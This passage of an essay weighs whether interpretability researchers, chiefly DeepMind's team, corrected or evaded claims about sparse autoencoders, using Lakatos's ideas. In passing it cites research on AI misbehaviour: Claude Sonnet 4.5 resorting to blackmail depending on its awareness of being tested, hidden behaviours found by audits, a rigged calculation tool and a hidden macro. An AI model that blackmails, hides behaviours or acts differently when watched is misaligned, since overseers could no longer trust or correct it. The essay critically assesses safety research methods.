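Researchers at Anthropic also changed their views, but not in the same way as the DeepMind team. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah set out "The Next Five Hurdles" and wrote that he would have described the field's key open problems differently a year earlier. In June 2026, long after the DeepMind team had given SAEs less priority, a post in *Circuits Updates* (2026) called SAEs a valuable tool and presented a new version of them.

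| Date | Who | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Neel Nanda, for himself | Interpretability might reduce risk in nineteen ways |
| 2022 | Elhage and colleagues | A complete list of features might support claims about a whole model |
| August 2023 | Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | Almost none of the theories of impact holds up |
| May 2024 | Stephen Casper | Nobody has shown that Anthropic's SAEs compete with other methods |
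| July 2024 | Chris Olah, Anthropic | The field faces five new hurdles |
| April 2025 | Dario Amodei, for Anthropic | The goal is to detect most model problems reliably by 2027 |
| May 2025 | Neel Nanda | No current research will detect deception with high reliability |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind's interpretability team | Complete reverse engineering should be one bet among several |
| December 2025 | Leo Gao, for himself | Full understanding is still worth pursuing |
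| June 2026 | Researchers at Anthropic | SAEs are a valuable tool |

The question of correction or evasion is mainly about Nanda's team. Three of the ten rows come from Nanda or his team, and in the year they became more modest, Amodei set an ambitious goal and Gao defended one. The disagreement hadn't split the field into camps. Nanda, Olah's colleague Jack Lindsey, Lucius Bushnaq and Casper all contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

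### Reasons to call it a correction

The DeepMind team had predicted that probes using a few SAE features would hold up better in unfamiliar conditions, and it acknowledged that this prediction failed. It also said that while working on SAEs in 2024, it "would certainly have predicted" that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract idea such as being tested. When Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a vector from a single pair of prompts worked better. This second example counts for less because the team described the prediction only after it knew the result.

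The team then cut back its own SAE research and said it had made "significant tactical errors". It still considered SAEs useful, but not useful enough to justify the field's level of investment in them. Lakatos thought it was honest to stay with a degenerating programme as long as the record was kept public. This team published the record and also left the programme. Hendrycks, one of its sharpest critics, thanked Nanda and said that most people change direction quietly.

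The team also adopted tests that it could fail. Its researchers should support a finding with evidence that makes sense outside interpretability. For example, showing that steering with a vector for test awareness changes how often a model resorts to blackmail is better evidence than finding a feature that seems to represent that awareness. They also have to try simple methods first, so a prompt can turn out to work better than a technique they spent months developing. Casper had asked for this kind of comparison, and the team credited him among the people who had made its points earlier. A team that wanted to avoid criticism would be unlikely to adopt a critic's standard, so the change was a correction, at least on SAEs.

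### Reasons to call it an evasion

The modest aims had been proposed before. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* included auditing for deception as a lower bar, in case interpretability proved harder than Nanda hoped. A sceptic could say that he prepared this fallback three years in advance so that failure would not count against the agenda.

But planning for failure can be good practice. Lakatos pointed out that Newton began with a model he knew was false, with one planet circling a fixed sun, and could foresee most of the changes it would need. Nanda also became less hopeful about the fallback, since by 2025 he no longer expected any current method to detect deception with high reliability.

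The wider scope is a more serious problem, because a team that may use any method to explain a model's behaviour will usually be able to report some success. This resembles the verbal repairs that Lakatos objected to, although DeepMind's team was open about the change. By the team's own definition, neither of its best-known examples, the shutdown puzzle and the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, is mechanistic interpretability, so widening the scope changed the subject of the research more than it corrected or evaded the earlier claims.

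The team also lets researchers explore freely and then choose a proxy task to fit their insights. Suppose an idea is worthless, but each of ten possible tasks has an independent 5% chance of seeming to confirm it. A researcher who tries all ten has about a 40% chance of finding a success to report.

Steering involves a similar risk. According to the team's account of Lindsey's work, many vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. If researchers kept trying vectors until misbehaviour rose and reported only the last one, selection alone could produce an alarming result. Lindsey's group was aware of this danger and thought researchers should choose a vector for how well it suppresses awareness of tests, not for its effect on misbehaviour.

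A task that researchers choose late can still be a fair test if they don't yet know the outcome. Venhoff and Arcuschin formed their idea about sentences that begin with "Wait" before they built the combined model, and the model could have failed. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues didn't use the model's refusals to find their features for known and unknown names, so the features could have turned out to have no effect on refusals.

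*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee et al., 2026) argues that interpretability has to produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. DeepMind's rule would come closer to this standard if researchers wrote down the task and the expected result before running the test.

### How the critics' demands changed

Critics can also be evasive, by asking for more each time researchers succeed. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2023), Casper discussed a benchmark that tests whether interpretability tools can find "Trojan horses" hidden in networks. In 2024 he wanted tools that could compete with other methods in practical applications. Later that year he added that, from a safety standpoint, even useful tools would be a waste unless they reduced risk on balance.

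In *EIS XIII*, Casper cited people who had been calling for practical, competitive tools since 2016, and he had put probabilities on specific achievements before he saw the results. He therefore does not seem to have raised his standard just because researchers have since found planted faults several times. His demand for a net benefit is also fair, but much harder to test.

Segerie's revised claim is that auditing for deception is much simpler without interpretability. This is weaker than his original claim, but later evidence could still have contradicted it. AuditBench mostly supports it, while the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is evidence against it.

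Hendrycks wrote in a comment on the DeepMind post that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety because he was sceptical of it. The omission shows he had doubts early, but it doesn't predict any particular failure. He also favours representation engineering, and steering vectors are typical of that approach. He could therefore count the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a success for representation engineering, although interpretability researchers who use DeepMind's wider scope count it as one for their own field.

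### Which revisions took a risk

After SAEs did badly against ordinary probes, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argued that they are a poor way to act on known concepts but a powerful way to discover new ones. The paper says this distinction cleanly separates the existing failures from the successes. But fitting a distinction to results already known is the kind of accommodation that Lakatos distrusted. Researchers had also originally hoped that SAEs would do more than discover concepts.

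But the paper recommends SAEs for auditing, where people look for behaviour nobody has described to them. Later tests could contradict that recommendation, and the early results, from AuditBench and from Anthropic's test on ordinary conversations, are mostly against it. The paper also proposes uses in the social and health sciences, which these tests don't cover.

*Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* gives a more precise rule. Interpretability may be practical where researchers can't use standard machine learning, for example because they lack suitable data, but it is unlikely to outperform it where they have good examples of the behaviour they want. The rule fits Rakuten, which couldn't train on its customers' private messages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which it was hard to write convincing tests. AuditBench shows that such an obstacle isn't enough to make interpretability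 the better choice. Its investigators had no examples of the hidden behaviour and still did best with black-box tools.

The DeepMind team's proposal to gather evidence about individual suspicious actions was a retreat, but it implied that a model's internals would help distinguish deception from honest mistakes. In 2026, Anthropic researchers used activations this way in the cases of the rigged calculation tool and the hidden macro. Both are successes of the kind the proposal implied, and they came from a different company. They would be stronger evidence if someone had measured how often such verdicts are wrong.

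Gao kept the research programme's hard core and changed its protective belt by training networks that are easier to understand. His group's correct prediction about nested lists is a very small example of the kind of success Lakatos admired in Halley's prediction of a comet's return. The work is much less convincing as a safety plan, because the group doesn't expect sparse networks ever to match the most advanced models.
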